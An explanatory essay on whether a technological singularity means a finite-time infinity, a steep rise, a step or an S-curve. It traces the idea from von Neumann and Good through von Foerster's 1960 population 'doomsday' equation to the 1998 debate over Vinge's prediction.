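# Is the technological singularity a vertical jump or a process that continues indefinitely?

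## What the word singularity means and what shapes growth can take

A technological singularity is a predicted turning point in technology, usually the arrival of machines smarter than people. Writers who expect one agree that change will become very fast, but they disagree about what a graph of it would look like. Some expect a sudden climb that then levels off, others expect acceleration with no end in view, and a few mathematical models give a date on which the modeled quantity becomes infinite. The name suggests the last of these, because in mathematics a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved, such as where a curve rises to infinity as it nears a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote. But neither of the two texts from which the modern idea descends involves an infinite quantity.

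### Von Neumann's remark and Good's argument

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who was a founder of game theory and an early planner of electronic computers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled one of von Neumann's conversations about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

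The remark is a single sentence with no quantity, curve or date, and Ulam does not say which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, a function near an "essential singularity" approaches no single value, not even infinity, so the term does not describe a vertical asymptote. Read literally, the phrase therefore suggests unpredictability more than a vertical line, though one remembered sentence is weak evidence for that reading, and Ulam used mathematical terms loosely elsewhere in the memoir. On the next page, for example, he describes von Neumann forecasting politics by "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique of extending a function beyond the region where it is known.

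*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical paper on technological forecasting, recounts how the American historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904. By 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" no later than 2025. For growth to produce such a line, the doubling time would have to shrink quickly instead of staying constant.

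The British statistician I. J. Good gave a reason why progress might speed up by itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

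Good's argument implies that machines will keep improving, but it doesn't establish how fast or how far. Suppose every machine designs a better one, and their abilities on some scale run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none ever reaches 2. If the improvements grew instead of shrinking, abilities would increase without limit. Good didn't specify a growth curve that would decide between these cases. One remark in his paper suggests a short jump: if engineers could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, he thought it fairly probable that doubling the cost would make it ultraintelligent.

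The philosopher David Chalmers later took Good's intelligence explosion as the core meaning of "singularity". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) placed this meaning between a loose one, in which rapid change has unpredictable consequences, and a "very strict" one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. An intelligence explosion is a singularity in Chalmers's sense even if speed and intelligence stay finite.

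### Two attempts to sort the meanings

By then several other people had defined the word. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had described it as "a future period" of extremely rapid change. *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes both definitions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky grouped such views into three schools in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. Each school has a modest core claim and a strong one.

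The Accelerating Change school holds that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to date future inventions. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart. The third school, Good's Intelligence Explosion, holds that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and that this ascent produces superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly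 every field) before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky complained that people mixed these views together even though the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting what the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the work, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies.

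None of the three strong claims involves infinity. One describes smooth exponential growth, another doesn't specify a curve, and the last describes steep growth that physical limits stop. Even the chain reaction doesn't imply a vertical line. Growth may look violent, but it is exponential if each link takes the same time.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a longer list. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, distinguished nine meanings, of which four concern the shape of growth directly:

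- *Accelerating change*: technology grows exponentially or faster.
- *Phase transition*: society or intelligence shifts to a new form of organisation, as life did when single cells combined into larger organisms.
- *Inflexion point*: growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration gives way to slowing down.
- *Infinite progress*: the rate of progress in some field goes to infinity in finite time.

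Sandberg noted that few people, if any, find the last entry plausible. The one possible exception on record is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose Omega Point theory places an infinite amount of information at the final collapse of the universe. Sandberg also thought the name "singularity" had done harm, because it led critics to assume the idea requires a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical.

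The inflexion point definition differs from the others because it places the singularity where progress begins to slow. Yudkowsky had seen it in an old FAQ by the Extropians, a transhumanist group, and objected that it was only a definition and that nothing followed from it. His objection is partly fair, but the definition does imply that progress eventually reaches a ceiling after its steepest period.

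### Three senses of "vertical"

People who call the singularity a vertical jump may mean that some quantity becomes infinite on a particular date. This is a precise property of an equation, and growth at a finite rate does not have it, however high the rate is.

More often, "vertical" means very steep but finite. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times larger after a year. That year's growth would look vertical on a chart covering two centuries, but like an ordinary slope on a chart that gave each day a centimetre.

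The word can also describe a step from one level to another, as when water becomes steam. In this sense, the two levels matter more than the speed of the change, and growth can continue at the upper level. A step can appear even when nothing has accelerated. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises along a straight line. For a long time, machines are so far below people that hardly anyone notices the improvement. Then they pass through the narrow human range and beyond it, and observers experience a sudden jump.

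People debating these senses tend to conflate three questions: how steep the rise is, whether it ends, and whether anyone can predict what comes after it. Answering one does not answer the others. Growth of 2% a year is slow but could in principle continue forever, while a steep rise could end abruptly after six months. Unpredictability does not require growth either. Sandberg cites Kay Hamacher's work on a model of market prices in which small errors about the present can increase until forecasts are worthless, even if nothing in the market grows. A curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, by contrast, can be perfectly predictable until that date. Predictability is also a matter of degree. Yudkowsky illustrates the Event Horizon claim by saying that nobody can foresee the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue without playing as well as it does. But a spectator who cannot foresee any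 of the moves may still correctly predict who will win.

How steep growth looks also depends on what one measures. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the standard rating of players, but the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. Measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent, the same programs have improved exponentially. Whether growth reaches infinity on a given date depends less on the measure, since a quantity and its logarithm either both reach infinity on that date or both fail to. But the choice of measure can still produce an infinity. If a machine's average time between mistakes goes to infinity on some date, this means only that its reliability on those tasks has reached 100%.

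### Four growth curves

Each of the standard curves follows from a rule relating how fast a quantity A grows to how large it already is. The growth rate, dA/dt, is the amount by which A rises per unit of time. In the examples below, A starts at 1 and at first grows by about 2% a year, with t measured in years.

**Exponential growth** keeps the percentage rate constant. The rule is dA/dt = 0.02A, and its solution is A = e^(0.02t), where e is about 2.718. Every doubling takes 34.65 years.

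**Double exponential growth** has a percentage rate that itself rises exponentially. Ord writes the rule as dA/dt = A log(A), with the natural logarithm. A quantity that starts at 1 would never grow under that rule because log(1) = 0, so the example uses the variant dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + log A) from Sandberg's survey. The solution is A = exp(e^(0.02t) − 1), an exponential of an exponential.

In **hyperbolic growth**, the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to A. The rule is dA/dt = 0.02A², and the solution is A = 50/(50 − t). In year 50 the denominator reaches zero and A becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, which is what "vertical" means mathematically.

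**Logistic growth**, the S-curve, begins like an exponential and slows as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 100, the rule is dA/dt = 0.02A(1 − A/100). The factor (1 − A/100) is close to 1 while A is small and falls toward zero as A approaches 100. The solution is A = 100/(1 + 99e^(−0.02t)).

| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
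| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 1.64 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | no value | 6.95 |
| 400 | about 2,980 | about 10^1294 | no value | about 97 |

After ten years all four are within 3% of one another, too close to distinguish in real data with ordinary errors. After 49 years the hyperbola is at 50, one year before it reaches infinity, while the exponential and the logistic still differ by less than 2%. Around year 230 the exponential is at 99 and the logistic is at 50, its inflexion point. After that the logistic gains less each year, and by year 400 it has almost stopped growing. Someone watching either curve for the first 50 years would have little reason to suspect a ceiling.

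The hyperbola is also deceptive. It takes 40 years to reach 5, nine more years to reach 50, and about eleven more months to reach 500. Beyond year 50 the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a stock of knowledge.

The logistic curve can also fit several descriptions, depending on the time scale. With a growth rate a thousand times higher, it climbs from 1 to 97 in under five months. A weekly chart shows fast growth followed by a slowdown, while a chart of a whole century shows what looks like a step, even though the curve's height and slope are always finite.

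### How infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time

The strange feature of the hyperbola is that it passes through every finite number before a fixed date. An example from the study of stock market bubbles makes this easier to accept. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, imagine a population of two that grows at 2% a year and so doubles in 34.65 years. At that moment the growth rate doubles too, to 4%, and the next doubling takes half as long. The rate then rises to 8%, and so on. The total time for all the doublings is

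34.65 + 17.3 + 8.7 + 4.3 + ... = 34.65 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 34.65 × 2 = 69.3 years.

The series in brackets has infinitely many terms, but each one covers half the distance left to 2, so the sum never passes 2. Sornette and Cauwels compare it to the paradox of Zeno, the Greek philosopher who argued that an arrow must always cover half the remaining distance and so can never arrive. In their example, the population reaches 1,024 after 69.16 years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all fall within the next seven weeks. The smooth hyperbola in the table reaches infinity sooner because its growth rate rises continuously rather than only after each doubling. Its doublings take 25, 12.5, 6.25 years and so on, which add up to 50 years.

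Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce a singularity. Under the double exponential in the table, the first doubling takes about 26 years, the second 17, the third 13, and the hundredth six months. These times also fall towards zero, but they fall roughly like the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, whose sum grows past any limit. So A is finite in every year, and the curve has no vertical asymptote. Ord's general test is to add up the time a quantity needs for each small gain on the way to infinity. If the total is finite, the model has a singularity. Squaring the logarithm in the double exponential rule, which gives dA/dt = 0.02A(1 + (log A)²), is enough to make A infinite in about year 79.

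Whether growth looks vertical can also depend on whose time is measured. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", an idea that goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, in which machines as capable as people take over chip design and double the speed of computers in two years of their own working time. The next generation thinks twice as fast, so its two years of work take one calendar year, and the generation after that needs six months. After four calendar years there have been infinitely many generations. In the machines' own working time, each doubling still takes two years, so growth is exponential and has no final date. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, separates an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and compares what participants and outside observers would experience.

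Chalmers adds that known physics rules out continuing such a process forever, and people who build models containing an infinity generally say the same. Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field believes the infinity will happen. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which extends a recent model of self-improving AI, notes that the model's creators took "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where their equations break down. Exponential models have a similar limit, since a population that compounds for decades eventually runs short of food or room. A hyperbola can likewise fit a long stretch of real growth but fail as the curve approaches infinity.

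Sornette and Cauwels used that failure to analyze the price of Bitcoin, which rose at an average rate of almost 700% a year before it crashed in late November 2013. An exponential curve fitted to the price climbed too fast for most of the period and too slowly at the end, because the growth rate had been increasing. A hyperbola fit much better. They took its vertical asymptote as a sign that the trend had to break around the date where the asymptote lay, and the price fell.

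## The population equation that reached infinity in November 2026

The best-known hyperbola of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, and his co-authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

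### Why a larger population might grow faster

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth. As a population rises, its members compete harder for food and predators find them more easily, so each individual adds less to the next generation. The simplest version of this assumption produces the logistic curve. Von Foerster and his co-authors accepted that the curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes, but they thought people were different because people communicate. Communication lets them form coalitions, until the whole population acts like one player in a two-person game against nature. A larger coalition may be more versatile and effective, reducing deaths from hazards and improving living conditions. The growth of cities and mass communication made this plausible.

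They turned the idea into an equation by letting the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) rise with the population N:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1/k) × N

Here a₀ and k are constants estimated from data. If k equals 1, this is the rule for hyperbolic growth. Other positive values of k also make N infinite on a finite date.

Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that seemed to be copied from another source. The best fit was

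N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent had a margin of error of only 0.009, so the data had picked out almost exactly the simple hyperbola. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

Under this equation the percentage growth rate is 99 divided by the number of years left, and each doubling takes about half the remaining time. In 1960 the population was doubling roughly every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

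The exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had an error of plus or minus five and a half years. That range runs from May 2021 to May 2032. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but rounding left about four days to choose from.

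The article was also a serious intervention in a dispute about population control. Optimists thought technology would always feed more people, while pessimists expected resources to run out. Von Foerster and his co-authors sided with the optimists on food. Because the population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions, they expected food production to keep pace for at least three more generations. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a social control mechanism that would hold the population at a chosen level. They estimated that this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family.

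Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls that von Foerster, in conversation, described the article as a tongue-in-cheek way of saying that humanity should act before the planet's limits took effect. The 1960 text also presents the infinity as a reason to change course. The failure of the date therefore counts against the equation as a description of population growth after 1960, but not against anything its authors believed would happen.

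### What the population did

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| mid-2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For three decades the equation underestimated the population. Willms noted in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, about halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern, also interviewed by Gibbs, dates the loss of accuracy to around 1993. After that the two columns diverge rapidly. The margin of error doesn't explain the gap, because moving the date to May 2032 without changing the other constants still gives almost 15 billion people in 2020.

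On 13 November 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by a little under 1% a year. These figures are extrapolated from the United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion for 2025. Sputnik's *联合国粮农组织：2015年以来全球人口增长8亿* (2026) reports that estimate and an increase of 800 million since 2015, or about 1% a year. The equation has the population growing more than sixfold over the same ten years.

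The growth rate fell below the equation's prediction long before the population did. Between 1960 and 1974 the population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, faster than the equation's 1.7%. From 1974 to 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year against the equation's 2.2%, and from 1987 to 1999 by 1.5% against 3.0%. The lead built up in the 1960s and early 1970s hid this slowdown for almost twenty years, so in 1990 the equation still looked accurate to anyone who compared only the population totals.

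The equation stopped fitting the data because of the demographic transition. In most societies before the nineteenth century, birth and death rates were both high, so populations grew slowly. Better medicine, sanitation and food supplies then cut death rates while birth rates stayed high, and populations grew fast. Later, parents chose to have fewer children, and growth slowed. In von Foerster's equation, better living conditions can only raise the growth rate, but in the second half of the transition, growth slowed as conditions improved.

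The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors had called for. Some governments promoted smaller families, but no central mechanism brought the cut about. The rate is still falling, and the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague estimate that women worldwide now have about 2.2 children each, or fewer, which may already be too few to replace the present generation. Their model, described in 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), has the population peaking at 9 billion in 2056 instead of heading for infinity. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

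### Why the long fit misled

Von Foerster and colleagues thought their extrapolation was modest because, counted in years, it went only 4% beyond the last observation. But it was enormous when counted in population doublings. By their equation, the population had doubled fewer than five times between year 0 and 1958, and would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

The early data were also weaker than the 7% error suggests. For year 0 the equation gives about 95 million people, while the later estimate used by Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, is about 300 million. They also point out that figures for past centuries all come from statistical models, since nobody took a world census. Some of the record's smoothness may therefore come from the methods used to reconstruct it.

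A good fit also did not rule out other curves. The economist Robin Hanson fitted long-run economic growth with a series of exponentials, none of which reaches infinity. Von Foerster and his co-authors ran their own equation backwards for fun, and it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of when the universe began. They explained that the assumption of communication is meaningless that far back. The same objection applies going forward, because the assumption that cooperation leads to more surviving children stopped holding within a few years of publication.

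### Kremer's model of people and ideas

The coalition mechanism was loose and did not explain what a larger population produces that makes it grow faster. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed an answer, which Johansen and Sornette set out in three steps.

Kremer assumed that for almost all of history, better technology led to more people and hardly any increase in output per person. Output per person therefore stays fixed at the subsistence level, the amount needed to survive and raise children. Total output depends on technology A and the number of people L, with diminishing returns: on the same land, twice as many farmers grow less than twice as much food. Finally, more people have more ideas, and new ideas build on old ones, so

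dA/dt = BLA

where B is a constant. The percentage growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population.

Suppose the returns diminish in such a way that output rises with the square root of A × L. If technology doubles, the land can then support exactly twice as many people at subsistence. The population must grow at the same percentage rate as technology, and that rate is proportional to the population itself. The result is

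dL/dt = BL²

which is hyperbolic growth again. Other degrees of diminishing returns change the constant but not the square.

Kremer tested the model with population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population size. The model also implies that, among regions cut off from one another, the most populous should have advanced fastest. That matches the historical order, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The comparison is suggestive, but it involves only a few regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

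Kremer's version is more useful than von Foerster's for understanding the break because each link in the loop is a separate assumption. The assumption that failed was fixed output per person. In the industrial era, output began to grow much faster than the population, people became richer, and they had fewer children, so more ideas no longer led to more people. That was enough to end the population's hyperbolic growth, whether or not the link from people to ideas also weakened.

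### The singularity as a change of regime

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question with forty more years of data. They used United Nations population figures from year 0 to 1998, estimates of world economic output over the same period, and several stock market indices, including a version of the Dow Jones extended back to 1790. All had grown faster than exponentially. They looked for a date at which each would become infinite.

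The population data did not determine a single date for the singularity. The hyperbola-like curve captured the acceleration whether the date was fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050. Later dates fitted recent centuries better and earlier centuries worse. When the date was left free, the computer's best fit put it at 2078. Adding a wave to the curve, with peaks that come closer together as the date approaches, cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size. The best fit with the wave put the date at 2056, although another solution put it at 2079.

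To test how much the date depended on particular observations, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out some of the earliest or latest points or adding one. Seven gave dates they summarised as 2052, plus or minus ten years, but the version that stopped in 1970 gave a clearly different result. A fit to the Dow Jones gave 2053, and they took the agreement as a sign that population and markets belonged to a single process of growth.

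That agreement is less impressive than it looks. A curve with an added wave has more adjustable parts, so its closer fit to a small number of points is not surprising. For the Dow Jones, they rejected most of the fits because some fitted values fell outside ranges they considered reasonable, based partly on their earlier work on market crashes. Simpler fits to the Dow Jones and the S&P index gave 2068 and 2067.

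Johansen and Sornette saw a singularity in a model of a natural process as an idealisation that "foreshadow[s] an important transition", and did not expect the population to become infinite. They compared it to a coin spinning on a table, which wobbles faster and faster as it settles. In an idealised model, the coin makes infinitely many turns before a fixed moment. In reality, friction prevents this by stopping the coin abruptly, but the model correctly predicts that the spinning is about to end.

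On this reading, the slowdown after 1970 supports the model. The growth rate peaked about 80 years before the critical date, a gap of only 4% of the two thousand years studied, so they concluded that humanity had already entered the transition. They considered three possible outcomes, which were a severe recession caused by environmental damage, a gradual shift towards a society that values knowledge over material wealth, and the settlement of other planets. Settling other planets could start a new acceleration that ended in another singularity, probably centuries later.

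The demographic transition was a change of regime, so they have a point. But their claim is hard to test, because they counted deceleration as the beginning of the singularity, and continued acceleration would have counted as an approach to it. The 4% also depends on the starting date. Most of the acceleration has come since 1800, and 80 years is about a third of the time from 1800 to 2052.

Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, object that a hyperbolic equation leaves out the things that will stop the growth, such as shortages and changes in what people want, so there is no reason to expect these to take effect near the date when the equation reaches infinity. The paper mentions a fit in which economic output per person became infinite in 2005, and its authors regard that date's closeness to the 2008 financial crisis as a coincidence.

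They also argue that the infinity comes from treating growth as continuous. Real populations change in steps, one birth or death at a time, and a model that moves in steps has a finite value at every date. If the hyperbola that started at 1 and became infinite in year 50 is updated only once a year, it reaches just 18 in year 50. It passes a million in year 57, so its growth is still explosive, but it has no vertical asymptote.

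Their own explanation for the population curve is that reproduction involves pairs, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the population. This is hard to take literally, since people in a large city do not each have a thousand times as many children as people in a town one thousandth its size. But it gives the same equation as Kremer's ideas and almost the same one as von Foerster's coalitions. Fitting the curve cannot show which mechanism is at work, or therefore what would have to change for the growth to stop.

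### The dates that earlier observers would have found

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues tested their predicted date by asking what the same method would have predicted with less data. They reported that Charlemagne, around the year 800, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. They claimed their own prediction was accurate to within about ten years.

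Bellina and colleagues use this test to show that the date depends heavily on the last observation, but they retell it incorrectly. In their version, Charlemagne would have placed the singularity 300 years after his own time and Napoleon 30 years after his, so it would always be somewhat ahead of the observer. In the original, the estimates approach 2026. This is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because the errors are measured from the date that von Foerster and his co-authors had just fitted, not from an actual event. As estimates include more of the same data, they tend to approach the estimate based on all of it.

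Johansen and Sornette list the years in which the population reached each billion, which allows a simpler test that continues past 1960. Only one simple hyperbola passes through any two points, and the date at which it reaches infinity is easy to calculate. The last row uses the United Nations estimate for 2025 and the increase since 2015.

| Period | Population (billions) | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
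| 1804–1927 | 1 to 2 | 2050 |
| 1927–1960 | 2 to 3 | 2026 |
| 1960–1974 | 3 to 4 | 2016 |
| 1974–1987 | 4 to 5 | 2039 |
| 1987–1999 | 5 to 6 | 2059 |
| 2015–2025 | 7.4 to 8.2 | about 2117 |

In 1960, extrapolating from the two most recent population figures would have put infinity in 2026, von Foerster's year. By 1974, the same method gave an earlier date, 2016, which was 42 years away. After that, the predicted date receded faster than time passed. Infinity was 60 years away in 1999 and more than 90 years away in 2025.

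A fitted vertical asymptote therefore indicates that the percentage growth rate has been rising, so an exponential forecast may be too low in the near term, as it would have been in 1960. The pattern has to fail before the asymptote's date, but it can fail much earlier. In this case, growth began to slow 56 years before the date. The date doesn't indicate whether famine, crowding or smaller families will end the pattern. Recalculating the date as new data arrive is more useful, because it should stay roughly the same if growth is still hyperbolic. By 1987 it had moved from 2016 to 2039, about six years before the population fell below the equation's values.

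## Vinge's singularity and the 1998 debate about its steepness

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who also taught at San Diego State University, made the prediction that turned "singularity" into a familiar word. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Unlike von Foerster's curve, his prediction had no equation or exact date. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited other writers and researchers to criticise the idea, and much of the argument that followed was about how steep the change would be.

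### Vinge's argument

Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become "awake" and smarter than people. A large network and its users might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman. Finally, biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates largely on the steady progress hardware had made. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His thirty-year forecast ended in 2023, but the wider range has about four years left.

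Vinge compared three ways of solving problems to explain why smarter-than-human minds would speed up progress. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the results of an action, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a similar change. Vinge added a version of Good's argument, saying he saw no reason why the new minds would not create still smarter ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

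These two arguments suggest different curves. The comparison with evolution suggests that progress moves from one speed to a much higher one and may then stay there. Good's loop suggests that generations keep getting shorter. Whether progress would then become infinite on a finite date depends on how quickly the generations shorten, which Vinge did not say.

Vinge wrote that the change might come "in the blink of an eye", and that people would find themselves in a "Post-Human era" a month or two after the first awakening, or even a day or two. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century. He called this "an exponential runaway", but the term is imprecise because an exponential curve has no point at which it starts to run away.

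Vinge chose the word "singularity" because he expected old models to fail, not because of the shape of a growth curve. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he expected society to have more new technology than it would ever properly absorb.

Vinge also described how the singularity might fail to happen. Single brain cells might do far more computing than most researchers assumed, in which case the computers of 1992 fell short of a brain by a factor of up to ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the design of better hardware, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. This would look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress", much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Vinge therefore considered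 both a near-vertical rise and an S-curve possible, depending on whether machines could take over the design work.

### Bostrom's three claims

Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Vinge answered them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. Eight of the comments were reprinted in an anthology as *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

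The philosopher Nick Bostrom complained that people used "the singularity" for at least three different things:

- *Verticality*: a point in time when "the speed of technological development becomes extremely great".
- *Superintelligence*: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- *Unpredictability*, or a *prediction horizon*: a point in time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

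Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, but he couldn't tell which of them belonged to the definition of the singularity. It was unclear, for example, whether a singularity would have happened if the first two came true and the third did not. He regarded this as a purely verbal question, but thought it was worth settling so that people would stop talking past one another.

Verticality in this sense is a claim about speed alone. An "extremely great" speed is still finite, and the definition sets no threshold for it and allows it to last for a week or forever. Bostrom later put the question in a more measurable way. In *Past developments and present capabilities*, the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, he set aside "the miscellaneous notions" that people group under the word singularity. Later in the book, he asked how long it would take to go from human-level machines to superintelligence.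 *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide, lists his answers as a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one lasting months or years, and a fast one lasting minutes to days.

In 1998 Bostrom used nanotechnology, the manufacture of objects molecule by molecule, to distinguish fast progress from a singularity. He thought nanotechnology without superintelligence would make progress very fast by today's standards, but people would still have to design the complex machines it could build, which he expected to take years. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still produce a singularity, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days. Vinge agreed about nanotechnology without superintelligence and thought that progress would level off, because the tools and design problems would become too complex for people.

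Bostrom doubted that the singularity would be unpredictable, and his reasoning implies that a steep rise would end in a final state. A superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, and it would have the power to arrange the world accordingly. Each plausible set of values therefore defines a final state that contains as much as possible of whatever those values favour. Bostrom expected history to follow one of these "tracks" to its final state. Progress in any one region would then stop when there was nothing left to improve by the chosen standard. He also expected the new civilisation to spread outwards as a sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. The sphere's volume would grow with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential growth.

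### Vinge's answer on verticality and infinity

Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". His core idea consisted of two claims, neither about speed: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

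Vinge argued for verticality using the earlier comparison with evolution, which *Singularity* (1998), one of Hanson's posts to the mailing list, quotes in full. Life first adapted through natural selection. Then people learned to run simulations in their heads and adapted several orders of magnitude faster, and now they were building devices that could run simulations faster still. Vinge thought this last speedup would have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase". He also imagined one or two phases beyond it, but called this a "frail and indefensible conjecture".

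On this account, whether change looks vertical depends on the observer's timescale. Ten thousand years of farming and cities would look vertical on a chart of evolutionary time, but the people who lived through them saw slow change in most centuries. Minds living in the next phase might likewise see steady progress where humans see a vertical jump. The comparison makes a large change of speed seem possible, but two earlier phases are not enough to predict how large the next change will be or how long it will take to arrive.

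Vinge told three of the commentators that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, by way of general relativity, to mean "a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description has to replace it. He repeated this in the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, which define a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

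Sandberg interprets infinities in growth models similarly. Newton's theory of gravity gives an infinite force between two points at zero distance, and physicists treat this as a limitation of the theory, which still works well everywhere else.

### Broderick's Spike

The Australian writer Damien Broderick had already called Vinge's idea "the Spike", also the title of his 1997 book, because he thought technology's exponential curve looked like a spike on a graph of progress against time. He put it around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020, but said that its date and slope remained elusive. How steep the curve looks depends on the graph's time scale, so the graph alone doesn't identify a special year.

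Broderick also passed on three varieties of singularity that Sandberg had distinguished, years before his longer list of nine:

- *Transcension*: people change into something completely different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by moving their minds into computers.
- *Inflexion point*: the middle of the S-curve, as in the longer list.
- *Wall*: the same idea as Bostrom's prediction horizon.

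Only the inflexion point describes the shape of growth. The wall concerns what observers know, and Broderick noted that it resembles the transcension only because of their ignorance. Sandberg considered the transcension the most dangerous of the three ideas because many discussions stopped at the claim that nobody could predict anything after it, as religious discussions may stop at the will of God.

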